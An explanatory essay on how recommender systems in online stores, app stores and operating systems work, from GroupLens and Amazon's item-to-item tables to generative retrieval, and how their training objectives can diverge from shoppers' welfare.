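# Recommender systems in online stores and operating systems, and whose goals they serve

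## Recommender systems and the parties they serve

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will respond to and uses the prediction to choose or order what that person sees. Online stores use them for products, app stores for apps, and operating systems for files and apps. Amazon's bookshop had an early one. *Recommender Systems in E-Commerce* (Schafer, Konstan and Riedl, 1999) describes a "Customers who bought" list on each book's page, which showed other books that its buyers frequently purchased. The Windows 11 Start menu has a "Recommended" section that shows recent files, frequently visited websites, newly installed apps and sometimes promotions for apps from Microsoft, according to Pureinfotech's *How to disable 'Recommended' section from Start menu on Windows 11*. The platform is the company that runs the store, app store or operating system, and so controls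 what appears.

Product search fits the same definition, even though the shopper has asked for something, because thousands of products may match a query such as "kettle" and software has to decide which ones come first. Schafer and colleagues already counted ordered search results as a kind of recommendation, because the film site Moviefinder.com let customers sort query results by how much they would probably enjoy each film. The EU's Digital Services Act also includes search results. Article 3(s), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers automated systems that an online platform uses to suggest information or set its order or prominence, and it expressly includes the results of a search that the user started.

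### From readers' ratings to purchase records

Grundy recommended novels to readers after a short interview. *RecSys 20×20*, a list of milestones in recommender systems, dates it to 1979. The program sorted each reader into a stereotype and looked up the book preferences that its author had written in by hand for that stereotype (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011, *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*).

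*Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for people who received far more mail than they could read. Tapestry drew on the judgement of other readers. Users attached notes to documents, and their colleagues wrote filters based on those notes and on replies. Someone with no time for a busy newsgroup could ask for every message that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had answered. The software ran these queries but did no learning, so users had to know already whose judgement was worth following.

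GroupLens removed that requirement two years later. It served readers of Usenet, a worldwide collection of public discussion boards, who scored articles from 1 to 5. A server compared each pair of readers on the articles both had scored and computed a correlation, from −1 for consistent disagreement to +1 for consistent agreement (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, *GroupLens*, 1994). To predict a reader's score for a new article, the server started from that reader's average score and adjusted it by how far other people's scores for the article were above or below their own averages, weighting each person by their correlation with the reader. In the paper's worked example, Ken tends to agree with Meg and disagree with Lee, so Meg's high score for a new article and Lee's low score both raise Ken's predicted score.

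The GroupLens server calculated from the ratings that Meg was a good guide to Ken's taste, without a programmer specifying this, and further ratings would change the result. In this modest sense GroupLens was a learned AI system, and when stores adopted the technique in the late 1990s, recommenders became one of the first kinds of learned system that ordinary consumers encountered daily. Banks had used statistical models to score loan applicants for longer, but applicants did not see the scoring, whereas shoppers saw recommendations on the page at every visit. Some systems called recommenders were not learned. Among the six commercial sites that Schafer and colleagues examined in May 1999, Reel.com had editors choose its film suggestions, and eBay's seller profiles were tallies of customer feedback.

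The term "recommender system" dates from 1997. The developers of Tapestry had coined "collaborative filtering", but Resnick and Varian (1997) preferred a broader term in *Recommender Systems*. The people whose opinions the software used might never knowingly collaborate with anyone, and the software could point out good items as well as screen out bad ones.

The move into stores changed the evidence that the software learned from. GroupLens learned from opinions. Its designers told readers to "assign the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article", and a reader who rated dishonestly got worse predictions in return. Amazon's first recommender, BookMatcher, also asked for opinions, but it needed 20 or more ratings before it could suggest anything, and it leaned heavily toward bestsellers. So recalls Linden (2006), in *Early Amazon*, the engineer who wrote its replacement as a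 side project. The replacement, Instant Recommendations, could work from just a couple of ratings or purchases, and it eventually became the backbone of much of Amazon's personalization. (Amazon's later "item-to-item" method, which compares products instead of people, belongs to the next section.)

Purchases are plentiful, and recording them takes no effort from the shopper, but they are weaker evidence of what the shopper thinks. CDNOW, a music store of the time, treated every purchase as a sign that the customer liked the album, but it had to give customers a way to go back and mark an album "own it but dislike it".

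 The default was a positive rating, and the customer could correct it afterwards.

### Who has a stake

Anyone could run a GroupLens rating server, but a store controls its own recommender and decides what it is for. Four parties have a stake in the result. The user wants a suitable item at a fair price without a long search. The platform pays for the software and earns a margin, a commission or a fee. Sellers want customers to see their goods, and on many sites the platform is also a seller. Advertisers pay for a position or for clicks, and in a store they are usually sellers too.

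Jannach and Zanker (2022), in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, give the example of a hotel-booking site. The guest wants the hotel that fits best. A hotel chain may want the site to promote its properties that have empty rooms that month, and the site may prefer the hotels that pay the highest commission. Jannach and Zanker expect a limit to how far the site can favour itself, because guests who get poor suggestions book less and stop trusting the list, and neglected hotels grow dissatisfied. The limit is probably loose, because a guest sees only one list and cannot compare it with the list that would have suited them better.

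### Four goals that people run together

The stated goal is what the company says its suggestions are for. Microsoft's *Start menu* page advertises recommended files with the words "Save time, find it faster". A 2024 update added apps from Microsoft's store to the same part of the menu. The update note, quoted in MSPowerUser's *Windows 11 app recommendations AKA the ads in the Start Menu*, said the purpose was to help users discover great apps and that the apps came from "a small set of curated developers".

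Engineers cannot directly program a goal such as "help users discover great apps", so they choose a quantity they can measure, called the objective. They train a model to maximise it, or the company uses it to decide whether to keep a change. A common objective is the conversion rate, the share of visits or searches that end in a purchase or download.

The company's commercial goal is broader than any such number, and may be profit over several years or customers who keep coming back. User welfare is how well off the user is as a result, by their own considered judgement. Economists often approximate it by consumer surplus, which is the value of a purchase to the buyer minus the price and the effort of finding it. Someone who pays $40 for a sleeping mat worth $60 to them, after a search they would have paid $2 to avoid, gains $18.

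Schafer and colleagues described these goals in a single paper. In the abstract, the system recommends the products a customer "will find most valuable"; a page later, they advise developers to choose a "moneymaking goal" and then an interface and a technique to suit it. They acknowledged that customers and stores might be best served by different systems. They thought the best system for customers might well be one that works automatically and keeps no history, since it leaves people free to shop anywhere. Stores, they thought, would do better with a system that remembers customers and asks some effort of them, because people return to a site they have put effort into. Two of the three, Konstan and Riedl, wrote as insiders, having co-founded a company that sold recommender software to stores.

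During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon received more orders than it could deliver, and Sherwood News reported that the company was removing its "others also bought" suggestions so that people would buy less. This shows that Amazon regarded the suggestions as a way to raise sales, though not that they are bad for shoppers in ordinary times.

In the simplest case, one recommendation serves all four goals. A camper who has just bought a tent sees a good mat, buys it and sleeps well, and the store earns its margin. The goals diverge once the store has several mats to choose from. In the invented figures below, the store can put one of three mats at the top of the page, and finding any of them takes the buyer $2 worth of effort.

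| Mat at the top | Price | Worth to the buyer, after use | Buyers per 100 visitors | Store's profit per sale | Store's profit per 100 visitors | Consumer surplus per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and sound | $40 | $60 | 10 | $8 | $80 | $180 |
| Expensive | $70 | $75 | 7 | $20 | $140 | $21 |
| Handsome but thin | $40 | $30 | 14 | $8 | $112 | −$168 |

A model that maximizes conversion rate puts the thin mat first, and one that maximizes profit puts the expensive mat first, but the plain mat is best for shoppers. Returns can bring the store's interests closer to those of shoppers. If half the buyers of the thin mat send it back and each return costs the store $5, the store's profit on that mat falls from $112 to $21.

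Amazon used software to assign positions on its home page according to live experiments. Kohavi (2012), who had directed data mining and personalization at the company, recalled in a conference keynote that a credit-card offer kept winning the top slot because the very few people who clicked on it were very profitable. His team moved the offer to the shopping cart, with a simple calculation beside it, and he judged the result a success for both Amazon and its users.

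### How a company decides what to keep

Such experiments are mostly A/B tests. The company randomly shows some users version A of a page and others version B, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls the measure used to choose between the versions the "overall evaluation criterion". That measure is an objective in the sense above, regardless of what the underlying model was trained on.

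Amazon ran such a test on its shopping-cart recommendations. According to O'Reilly's *A/B Testing*, Linden got the idea in 1998 from the sweets that supermarkets place at the checkout for impulse buyers, and a senior vice-president of marketing opposed it for fear of distracting people from paying. Kohavi describes a trade-off between larger baskets and a lower conversion rate. The test strongly favoured the recommendations. It addressed the vice-president's concern about sales, but not whether shoppers were later glad of the extra items, which is a fair question to ask about a feature modelled on impulse buying.

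A test can also favour a change that plainly makes the product worse. A bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave the users in an experiment very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and that the advertisements looked better beside bad results. They respond by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

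queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A good search engine should let people finish what they came to do with fewer queries per session, and satisfied users should come back for more sessions. The paper therefore recommends sessions per user as the key measure to raise. Linden (2012) describes a similar problem at Amazon, where pop-up advertisements won A/B tests and stayed up for months until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

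Both companies found the error, and they had to care about it because customers who get poor service eventually go elsewhere. This is the best argument that commercial goals and user welfare converge. Its strength depends on the market. Users have to notice the decline and be able to switch, which is easier with a search engine than with the operating system on a computer they already own. The company also has to be patient. Jannach and Zanker note that A/B tests often last only a few weeks, and the pop-ups looked profitable for longer than that.

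### Measuring user welfare

Sessions per user is still a measure of behaviour. User welfare is harder to observe because the events a platform records most easily, clicks and purchases, happen before the user knows what the item is like. A click shows that an item caught the user's attention. In one field test of mobile-phone game recommendations that Jannach and Zanker describe, neither page views nor free demo downloads predicted which recommendations would lead to purchases. A purchase is stronger evidence that a user likes an item, but people sometimes dislike what they buy, as CDNOW's customers did with some of their albums.

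Consumer surplus is one of several partial measures available to researchers. To estimate it, they need to know what buyers would have been willing to pay, which they usually infer from how purchases respond to prices. This inference assumes that people's choices reflect what an item is worth to them, but a recommender can change those choices without changing the item's worth. Jannach and Zanker cite experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues in which people were willing to pay more for items with higher predicted ratings, even when the researchers had manipulated the ratings. An economist who calculates surplus from such choices will overestimate it.

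Measuring satisfaction some weeks after the purchase avoids this difficulty because the buyer has used the item by then, but many buyers never answer a survey or leave a review. Stores can record returns without a survey. Schafer and colleagues proposed in 1999 that stores treat a returned product as a negative rating, though they acknowledged that people return things for many reasons. Buyers probably keep products that disappoint them as often as they return products for other reasons, because a cheap item may not be worth the trip to the post office. Researchers can also measure regret by asking buyers whether they would make the same purchase again, which identifies even products that work well but that buyers wish they had never bought.

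Even a satisfied buyer who keeps the item can report only on the products they saw. The person who bought the expensive mat may be content with it and never learn that the store had a $40 one that would have served nearly as well.

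## How purchase records become suggestions

To pick suggestions out of a catalogue of millions of products, most stores begin with records of what other customers bought.

### Matching customers with customers

GroupLens compared readers by the scores they gave to articles, and a store can compare customers by their purchases in much the same way. Linden, Smith and York, in *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003), set out the usual version. Each customer becomes a list of numbers, one for every item in the catalogue. The number is positive if the customer bought the item or rated it well, negative if the customer rated it badly, and zero otherwise. The software compares two customers' lists, A and B, by the cosine of the angle between them:

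similarity(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

If the lists record only purchases, each as a 1, the top of the fraction is the number of items both customers bought, and the bottom is the square root of one customer's total times the square root of the other's. Suppose Ann bought a tent, a stove and a lamp, and Ben bought a tent, a stove and a sleeping mat. They bought three items each and have two in common, so their similarity is 2/3. The software finds the customers most similar to Ann, counts how many of them own each item she lacks, and suggests the most common ones, which might include the mat.

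This method, called user-based collaborative filtering, became too slow for large stores because the software has to compare Ann with everyone else while she waits for the page. By 2003, Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million items, and such an application typically had half a second to respond. Researchers had tested earlier methods on far smaller collections, such as one with 35,000 customers and 3,000 films. Working out everyone's neighbours in advance is also difficult because a customer's neighbours can change whenever any customer adds a purchase or a rating, as Ekstrand and colleagues explain.

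When a store's catalogue is large, customers' purchases overlap little. *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (Sarwar et al., 2001) points out that even an active customer has probably bought far less than 1% of the stock, since 1% of two million books is 20,000 books. For some customers, the software may find nobody with similar enough purchases to base suggestions on.

Engineers could save computing time by comparing Ann with only a sample of customers, by sorting customers into broad segments, or by leaving out the least popular items. Linden and colleagues argue that each of these shortcuts makes the suggestions worse. Leaving out unpopular items also harms their sellers, because the software can then never suggest those items, even to customers they would suit. A decision made to save computing time can therefore favour large sellers.

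### Amazon's table of related items

Amazon's item-to-item method compares products rather than customers. Before anyone visits, the software goes through the catalogue one item at a time. For a tent, it finds every customer who bought the tent, lists everything else they bought, and computes how similar the tent is to each of those items. It skips the many pairs of products that no customer has bought together. The result is a table of the most closely related items for every product.

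The cosine formula still works, with a list of buyers for each item in place of a list of items for each customer. Suppose 400 people bought the tent, 100 bought a sleeping mat and 60 bought both. The similarity between the tent and the mat is 60 ÷ √(400 × 100), or 0.30. If 10,000 people bought bin bags, including 120 of the tent's buyers, the similarity between the tent and the bin bags is 120 ÷ √(400 × 10,000), or 0.06. A simple count of shared buyers would have put the bin bags first. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the reason for not using such counts is that they would make a few bestsellers, such as Harry Potter books and trash bags, the top suggestions for everyone.

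When a customer arrives, the software looks up the related items for each of their past purchases and combines the lists. Ekstrand and colleagues give a simple way to do this, which is to add up the similarities:

score of item i for user u = sum of s(i, j) over every item j that u has bought

If a customer owns the tent and a stove, and the mat has a similarity of 0.30 to the tent and 0.20 to the stove, these add up to a score of 0.50. A lantern with similarities of 0.10 and 0.35 scores 0.45 and comes second. The score is useful only for ranking items and does not predict how much the customer would like the mat.

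Building the table is slow. In the worst case, the work grows with the number of customers times the square of the number of items, but most customers buy so little that in practice it is closer to customers times items. Amazon could still update the table every day with the computers of the early 2000s. Looking up suggestions for a shopper is fast because the work depends only on how many items that shopper has bought or rated, and two or three are enough for a useful list. A slightly old table does little harm because one more purchase barely changes the similarity between two products that already have many buyers.

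Linden and colleagues measured success by click-through and conversion rates, which they called important measures of advertising effectiveness. They reported that both rates "vastly exceed" those of banner advertisements and top-seller lists, but gave no figures. They also wrote that recommendations should help customers discover new, relevant and interesting items. They criticised keyword-based methods for failing at this, because such methods tend to offer more books by the same author, but they reported no measurement of discovery for their own method. As evidence of the quality of the suggestions, they cited research by Sarwar and colleagues, who had tested how closely methods like theirs predict people's film ratings.

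Untargeted banner advertisements are a weak baseline for judging recommendations. Someone who has just bought a tent is more likely to click on a mat than on such a banner, but might have bought the mat without the recommendation. The paper describes recommendations as "targeted marketing" and evaluates them as such. Amazon did give customers some control, with a page where they could rate their purchases and see why the store had suggested each item.

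### The correction for heavy buyers

Amazon used the method for years before its staff corrected an error in it. They had counted product Y as related to product X if buyers of X were more likely than the average customer to buy Y. But people who buy a lot are more likely than others to have bought any given product, including both X and Y, so unrelated products looked related.

Brent Smith and Greg Linden published a corrected formula in *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com* (2017). It treats each of a customer's other purchases as a separate chance to buy Y. Let P_Y be the share of all the store's purchases that are purchases of Y, and let n be the number of purchases, other than X, that a particular buyer of X has made. If Y has no connection with X, the chance that none of those n purchases is Y is (1 − P_Y)^n. The chance that at least one of them is Y is 1 minus this amount.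 Adding up these chances gives the number of X's buyers who would own Y by coincidence:

expected co-purchases = sum of [1 − (1 − P_Y)^n] over all buyers of X

If 1,000 buyers of X have each made 10 other purchases, and Y makes up 2% of all purchases, the chance that a given buyer has not bought Y is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.817. That leaves a chance of about 0.183 that the buyer has bought it, so about 183 of the 1,000 should own Y by coincidence. Multiplying 1,000 by 0.02 gives a naive estimate of 20, which counts only one other purchase per buyer. If 260 of the buyers actually own Y, the true excess is 77, but the naive excess is 240. Even if only 183 owned Y, as expected by coincidence, the naive excess would be 163.

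The formula adds up the buyers one by one because an average would hide the difference between heavy and light buyers. If half of the 1,000 had made one other purchase and the other half 19, the average would still be 10, but the expected number would fall to about 169.

Amazon then had to turn the comparison into a score, and Smith and Linden discuss several ways to do it. The table below applies three of them to the popular product Y and to an invented obscure product, Z.

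| Product | Expected buyers | Actual buyers | Excess | Excess ÷ expected | Excess ÷ √expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y (popular) | 183 | 260 | 77 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Z (obscure) | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ranking items by how far actual joint purchases exceed the expected number favours bestsellers. Dividing that excess by the expected number favours obscure items, sometimes based on only a few purchases, and dividing it by the square root of the expected number is a compromise. Whoever chooses the score therefore influences how often large and small sellers appear.

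Smith called the correction "a large improvement to recommendations quality". It probably helped shoppers as well as Amazon, because a camper has little use for a bestseller recommended only because heavy buyers buy so many things. But the formula still counts every purchase as a success, even when someone buys the handsome but thin mat.

### Matrix factorisation

Item-to-item tables contain no direct link between two products that no customer has bought together. Matrix factorisation can still connect them. The method starts from a grid with a row for each user and a column for each item, in which most cells are empty, and it estimates what the empty cells would contain. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe how. Each item i gets a short list of numbers, q_i, and each user u gets a list of the same length, p_u. The predicted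 rating is their dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

predicted rating = q_i · p_u

The lists typically contain 20 to 100 numbers. One number might turn out to measure how serious a film is, and the matching number how much a viewer likes serious films. If a film's list is (1.0, −0.5) and a viewer's is (0.8, 0.4), the product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which could mean 0.6 stars above the film's average rating. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. The software finds them by making this quantity as small as possible across all the known ratings r:

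sum of (r − q_i · p_u)² + λ(‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second part penalises large numbers to keep the model from simply memorising the ratings it was trained on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Purchase records contain no ratings, so engineers have to infer what customers like. Koren and colleagues describe a common approach, which assumes that customers probably like the products they buy and are probably not interested in the ones they don't. Repeat purchases increase confidence that a customer likes a product. Treating the lack of a purchase as a lack of interest favours products that the store already displays prominently, because customers also don't buy products they have never seen.

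Amazon found that the order of events also matters. In 2014 a team began building a neural network to fill in a grid of Prime Video customers and films. At first it did worse than a list of the most popular recent rentals, because most people wanted new releases and the network recommended neglected older films. The team then sorted each customer's viewing by date and trained the network to predict the next week or two. Amazon Science reports that the new version beat the item-to-item method by two to one. The team counted a success if a customer watched at least one of the top six suggestions within two weeks.

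### Choosing candidates from billions of products

Large stores now usually divide the work into stages, because running their most accurate model on every product would take too long. Candidate retrieval reduces the catalogue to a few hundred or a few thousand products. Scoring orders these, for example by how likely the shopper is to click on or buy each one. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. Retrieval is the easiest stage to overlook, but no later stage can show a product that it left out.

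Shopify provides software for online shops and runs an app where people can buy from many of them. Its catalogue has billions of products. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several programs retrieve candidate products at the same time. One proposes products the buyer has recently looked at. A newer one, SID-LLM, is a small language model that generates product codes instead of words.

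Shopify makes the codes from product descriptions. One model turns each product's content into 768 numbers, so that similar products have similar numbers. The software then assigns each product to the nearest of 8,192 groups. It subtracts that group's centre from the product's numbers, assigns the remainder to the nearest of another 8,192 groups, and repeats the step once more. The three group numbers are the product's "semantic ID". Two brands of trail shoe might share the first two group numbers and differ only in the third.

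SID-LLM learns to predict the next event in a buyer's history. Each event has a token for the time since the previous one, a token for the action, such as a click or a purchase, and the product's code. Shopify's engineers drop clicks after 30 days and abandoned carts after 90, but keep purchases of any age. They also noticed that people mostly return to things they have already seen, so a model trained only on histories learns to repeat them. To counter this, they added examples of buyers' first purchases of a new product, from a new merchant or in a new category. With these examples and the shortened histories, the model predicted about 10% more of people's later purchases of unfamiliar products in an offline test. The changes probably help shoppers who want something different, as well as merchants they have not yet tried.

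A predicted code often fits several products, so Shopify uses popularity to choose between them. It multiplies the code's probability by each product's share of the total popularity of all products with that code. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.10 to a code shared by two nearly identical mats, with popularity scores of 90 and 10. The mats score 0.09 and 0.01. A product that is the only one with its code scores 0.05 if that code has a probability of 0.05, so it ranks between the mats. The less popular mat may miss the list of 200 candidates even if it is cheaper.

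This rule raised the share of later purchases found among the top 50 suggestions by 15.8%, compared with taking one product per code. But people can buy only what they come across, so a product Shopify has already shown widely has an advantage in the test too. When Kangaspunta and colleagues trained their search model on the judgements of another language model, its results became more relevant by their measure, but it found slightly fewer of the products people had actually bought. They point out that shoppers may never have seen the better alternatives.

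For search, a second model rescores 250 of SID-LLM's candidates and passes on 100, ordered by a formula whose parts all run from 0 to 1:

0.5 × relevance + 0.3 × quality + 0.2 × SID-LLM's own probability

The quality score combines the product's ratings and popularity, how widespread its brand is, and how much its shop sells. If two products have the same SID-LLM probability, one with a relevance of 1.0 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.53 from these two parts, while one with a relevance of 0.8 and a quality of 0.9 gets 0.67. The second product ranks higher although it matches the search less well. Later models combine these candidates with others and reorder them, so the formula does not determine the final page.

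There is a good reason to include quality, since a shop with many sales and high ratings is less likely to disappoint. But a shop's sales also reflect its size and past visibility, and a new shop with an excellent product has neither. The same signals enter Shopify's main measure of search quality, which gives each result this many points:

100 × (2^(r + s) − 1) ÷ 15

Here r is the relevance grade, from 0 to 3, and s is the quality score, from 0 to 1. A perfect match from a shop with no quality score gets 46.7 points out of 100, the same as a result one relevance grade lower with the highest possible quality score. Shopify's engineers compared ways of making the product codes and found that fitting the groups to the 25 million products with the highest sales value gave better search relevance than fitting them to a random sample. That advantage may be partly circular, because the measure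 gives higher scores to products that sell.

In an A/B test on the home feed of Shopify's app, adding SID-LLM raised the number of orders attributed to the feed by 7.95% and the conversion rate by 9.85%. These are large gains for the feed, though shoppers may have placed some of those orders elsewhere in the app without the change.

Some companies build commercial value directly into retrieval. *VARG* (2026) describes a search system for Alibaba's Tmall store that favours candidates with higher "business value" and reserves places for them in the final ranking stage, so that they skip an earlier round of selection. In a 14-day test, it raised sales value by 1.45%. The same retrieval model can also serve different customers of the platform in different places, as in the two settings reported in *RedMall* (2026). In an advertising feed, the company judged the model mainly by value to advertisers,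 which rose by 2.24%. In ordinary shopping recommendations, it measured sales value, which rose by 1.08%, and the number of daily buyers, which rose by 0.95%.

### Scoring and re-ranking

Scoring models have fewer products to consider, so they can examine each one in more detail. Many now use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to process a long record of the shopper's behaviour. *LazFormer* (2026) describes one that replaced a smaller model on the home page of a large online store. In a two-week A/B test, orders rose by 3.38% and sales value by 9.85%, so the average order was worth about 6% more, either because people chose more expensive products or bought more at a time. Some shoppers may have found better products and others may have overspent, and the figures fit both explanations.

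People at the company decide which events the model should predict and how to combine the predictions into one ranking score. They can also include the store's margin in that score.

Re-ranking accounts for how products on a page affect each other. Five nearly identical mats might each score highly but make a poor list together. *DeGRe* (2026) describes a re-ranking model for Taobao Flash Shopping, a fast-delivery service owned by Alibaba. The model builds the list one product at a time, and was trained with an evaluator that the live system does not need. In an eight-day test on 2% of the traffic, it raised clicks per view by 2.85%, orders by 2.14% and sales value by 3.75%. Someone has to define what makes one list better than another. A more varied list might help the shopper most but earn the store less than a list with fewer cheap alternatives.

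### One model for the whole sequence

Dividing the work into stages also creates problems. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniRec* that the stages often have inconsistent objectives, that scoring models learn only from products that earlier stages let through, and that later stages cannot correct earlier mistakes. They built a single generative model to do the work of all the stages for Shopee, an online marketplace. It predicts the next product's category and then its code, which narrows the choice at each step.

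Some commercial choices are easier to locate in the single model. UniRec's training weights each example in proportion to the product's sales value, then adjusts the weight for what the company calls business priorities. Before that adjustment, a purchase of the $70 mat from the earlier example would count 1.75 times as much as a purchase of the $40 one. A higher price does not in itself make a purchase more beneficial to the shopper, so this weighting reflects Shopee's interest in revenue.

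Another of the team's choices helps less prominent products. In Shopee's data, the most displayed 10% of two-part code combinations received 87.9% of all views, which led the model to generate the same few combinations repeatedly. When making the codes, Wang and colleagues limited how much traffic any one group of products could represent. The share of views that went to the top 1% of full codes fell from 57% to 26%. The model also became more accurate, with the product a user chose appearing among its top 50 suggestions 54% of the time, up from 48%.

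In live tests, UniRec raised orders by 4.76% and sales value by 5.60% compared with Shopee's multi-stage system, and took 110 milliseconds per request instead of 266. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a larger gain on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, where a generative recommender produced 25.3% more sales value than a traditional one in a 15-day test. Most of that gain came from switching to a generative system, since the new recommender beat the site's existing generative one by only 3.4%.

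Wang and colleagues interpret UniRec's gains in clicks and other engagement as a sign of greater "user satisfaction". The click rate rose by 5.37%, but the published results include no survey of shoppers or figures for returns.

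## What the models are trained to predict

A scoring model learns from past cases with a known outcome. Each case describes a user, an item and the moment when the user saw it. It also has a training label, which is the recorded event that the model learns to predict, such as a click, a download or a purchase. Engineers usually pick an event that the company already records in large numbers. Their choice determines what counts as a good suggestion, even before the company considers profit margins or advertising.

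### Installs at Google Play

*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) describes a ranking model for Google's Play store, which then had over a million apps and more than a billion active users. The model estimated how likely the user was to install each app from the retrieval stage, and the store showed the apps with the highest estimates first.

Each training example was one display of one app to one user. The label was 1 if the user installed the app and 0 otherwise, and Google trained the model on more than 500 billion examples. The "wide" part of the model is a linear formula that memorises particular combinations, such as a user who has Netflix seeing Pandora, a music app. The "deep" part is a neural network that can also handle combinations missing from the records. The model adds the two parts and a constant to get a total, z, and converts it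 to a probability:

probability of install = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If the wide part contributes 0.7, the deep part −3.0 and the constant −0.7, then z is −3.0 and the probability is about 4.7%. Training adjusts the model to give similar cases a higher probability if the user installs the app, and a lower one if the user does not.

The formula contains no prices or revenue, but it still serves the goal of getting apps installed. Suppose 100 people see each of two torch apps. Six install the first, but five of them delete it the same evening because of its advertisements. Four install the second, and all of them keep it. The label counts only installs, so even a perfectly accurate model would rank the first app higher.

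Google tested the model for three weeks on 1% of users. The rate of app acquisitions on the store's main landing page was 3.9% higher than with an older model that had only a wide part. A model with only a deep part raised the rate by 2.9%, although it had done slightly worse than the older model at predicting past installs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a live system can try new recommendations and learn from the responses, which is impossible with fixed records. The live test was therefore a useful check on the offline test, but both counted installs, so an install that the user soon regretted would have counted as a success in either.

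### Clicks, downloads and relevance at Apple

Ten years later, *Scaling Search Relevance*, by Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues at Apple (2026), described an App Store search ranker that learns from labels for behavioural and textual relevance. Behavioural labels come from clicks and downloads. Textual labels grade how well an app fits the meaning of the search, so a budgeting app would get a high grade for "track my spending" even if few people had downloaded it after that search.

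Textual labels used to come only from human judges, who could grade just a tiny fraction of searches. Apple therefore trained a language model on their judgements to assign one of five grades based on the query and the app's metadata. On judgements held back from training, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80. A general-purpose model ten times as large scored 0.38. Apple then used its own model to produce millions of new labels in many languages.

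The same pair of query and app can appear twice in the ranker's training data, once with each kind of label. The engineers balance the two goals by changing the proportions of the two labels, for example to 90% and 10%, or to half and half. Users never see this ratio, but it determines how much weight the ranker gives to other people's past clicks relative to the meaning of the query.

Adding the new labels improved both behavioural and textual relevance in offline tests. The behavioural scores rose more, even though all the added labels were textual. In a worldwide A/B test, the conversion rate rose by 0.24%. If 500 in every 1,000 sessions had ended in a download before the change, about 501 would afterwards. Apple considers this a significant gain for a mature ranker. The rate rose in 89% of the company's storefronts.

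The gain was largest for rare searches, where there are few past clicks to learn from. This probably helped users, since someone who types an unusual query has a fairly specific need and an app that fits the words is more likely to meet it. Textual labels also give a new app a chance before it has attracted any clicks. But a judge working from metadata cannot tell whether a budgeting app adds up correctly, and Apple's main measure of the change was downloads. (Apple also sells places in App Store search, which belong to the section on app stores.)

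Neither company's label shows whether the user kept the app, found it useful, spent more inside it than they meant to or wished they had never installed it. Apple's music service uses a somewhat richer measure. It counts a search as successful if the user plays something for longer than a minimum time, adds it to their library or shares it, according to *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (Aggarwal, Le and colleagues, 2026). This is still a record of behaviour, but some of the behaviour comes after the listener has heard the music. An app store could similarly wait a week and count only the apps that people still open, but the labels would arrive later and the store would need more data about what people do on their phones.

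### Choice as evidence of preference

Using installs or purchases as labels assumes that people choose what is good for them. Economists call the general idea revealed preference, meaning that a person's choices show what they prefer. It has a lot to recommend it, because users know more about their own needs than the platform does, and they constantly make choices that the platform can record without a survey.

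Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question the assumption that people's behavior shows what they want. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

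One mathematical model represents a person looking through a stream of posts or videos. The platform in the model wants only to make its users better off, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

After each item, there is a probability p that the item has hooked the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. It gets an average value v from each item for as long as it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. On average:

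items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the time after that, when the user gains nothing more but cannot stop until an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self can foresee this, so the user stays away if the net value would be negative.

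With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the model gives these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, visits get longer and users get less out of them. Engagement peaks when moreishness reaches 0.8, the point at which the visit becomes worthless to the user. The user quits if moreishness rises slightly further. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever only moreishness varies. They compare it to people who use a service heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

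A platform whose A/B tests measure only visit length cannot tell this from a real improvement. Starting from the top row of the table, the platform could raise q to 0.75 by finding content that interests the reflective self for longer. Visits would grow from two items to four, and their value to the user would double to 8. Raising p to two-thirds would also lengthen visits to four items, but their value would fall to 2.

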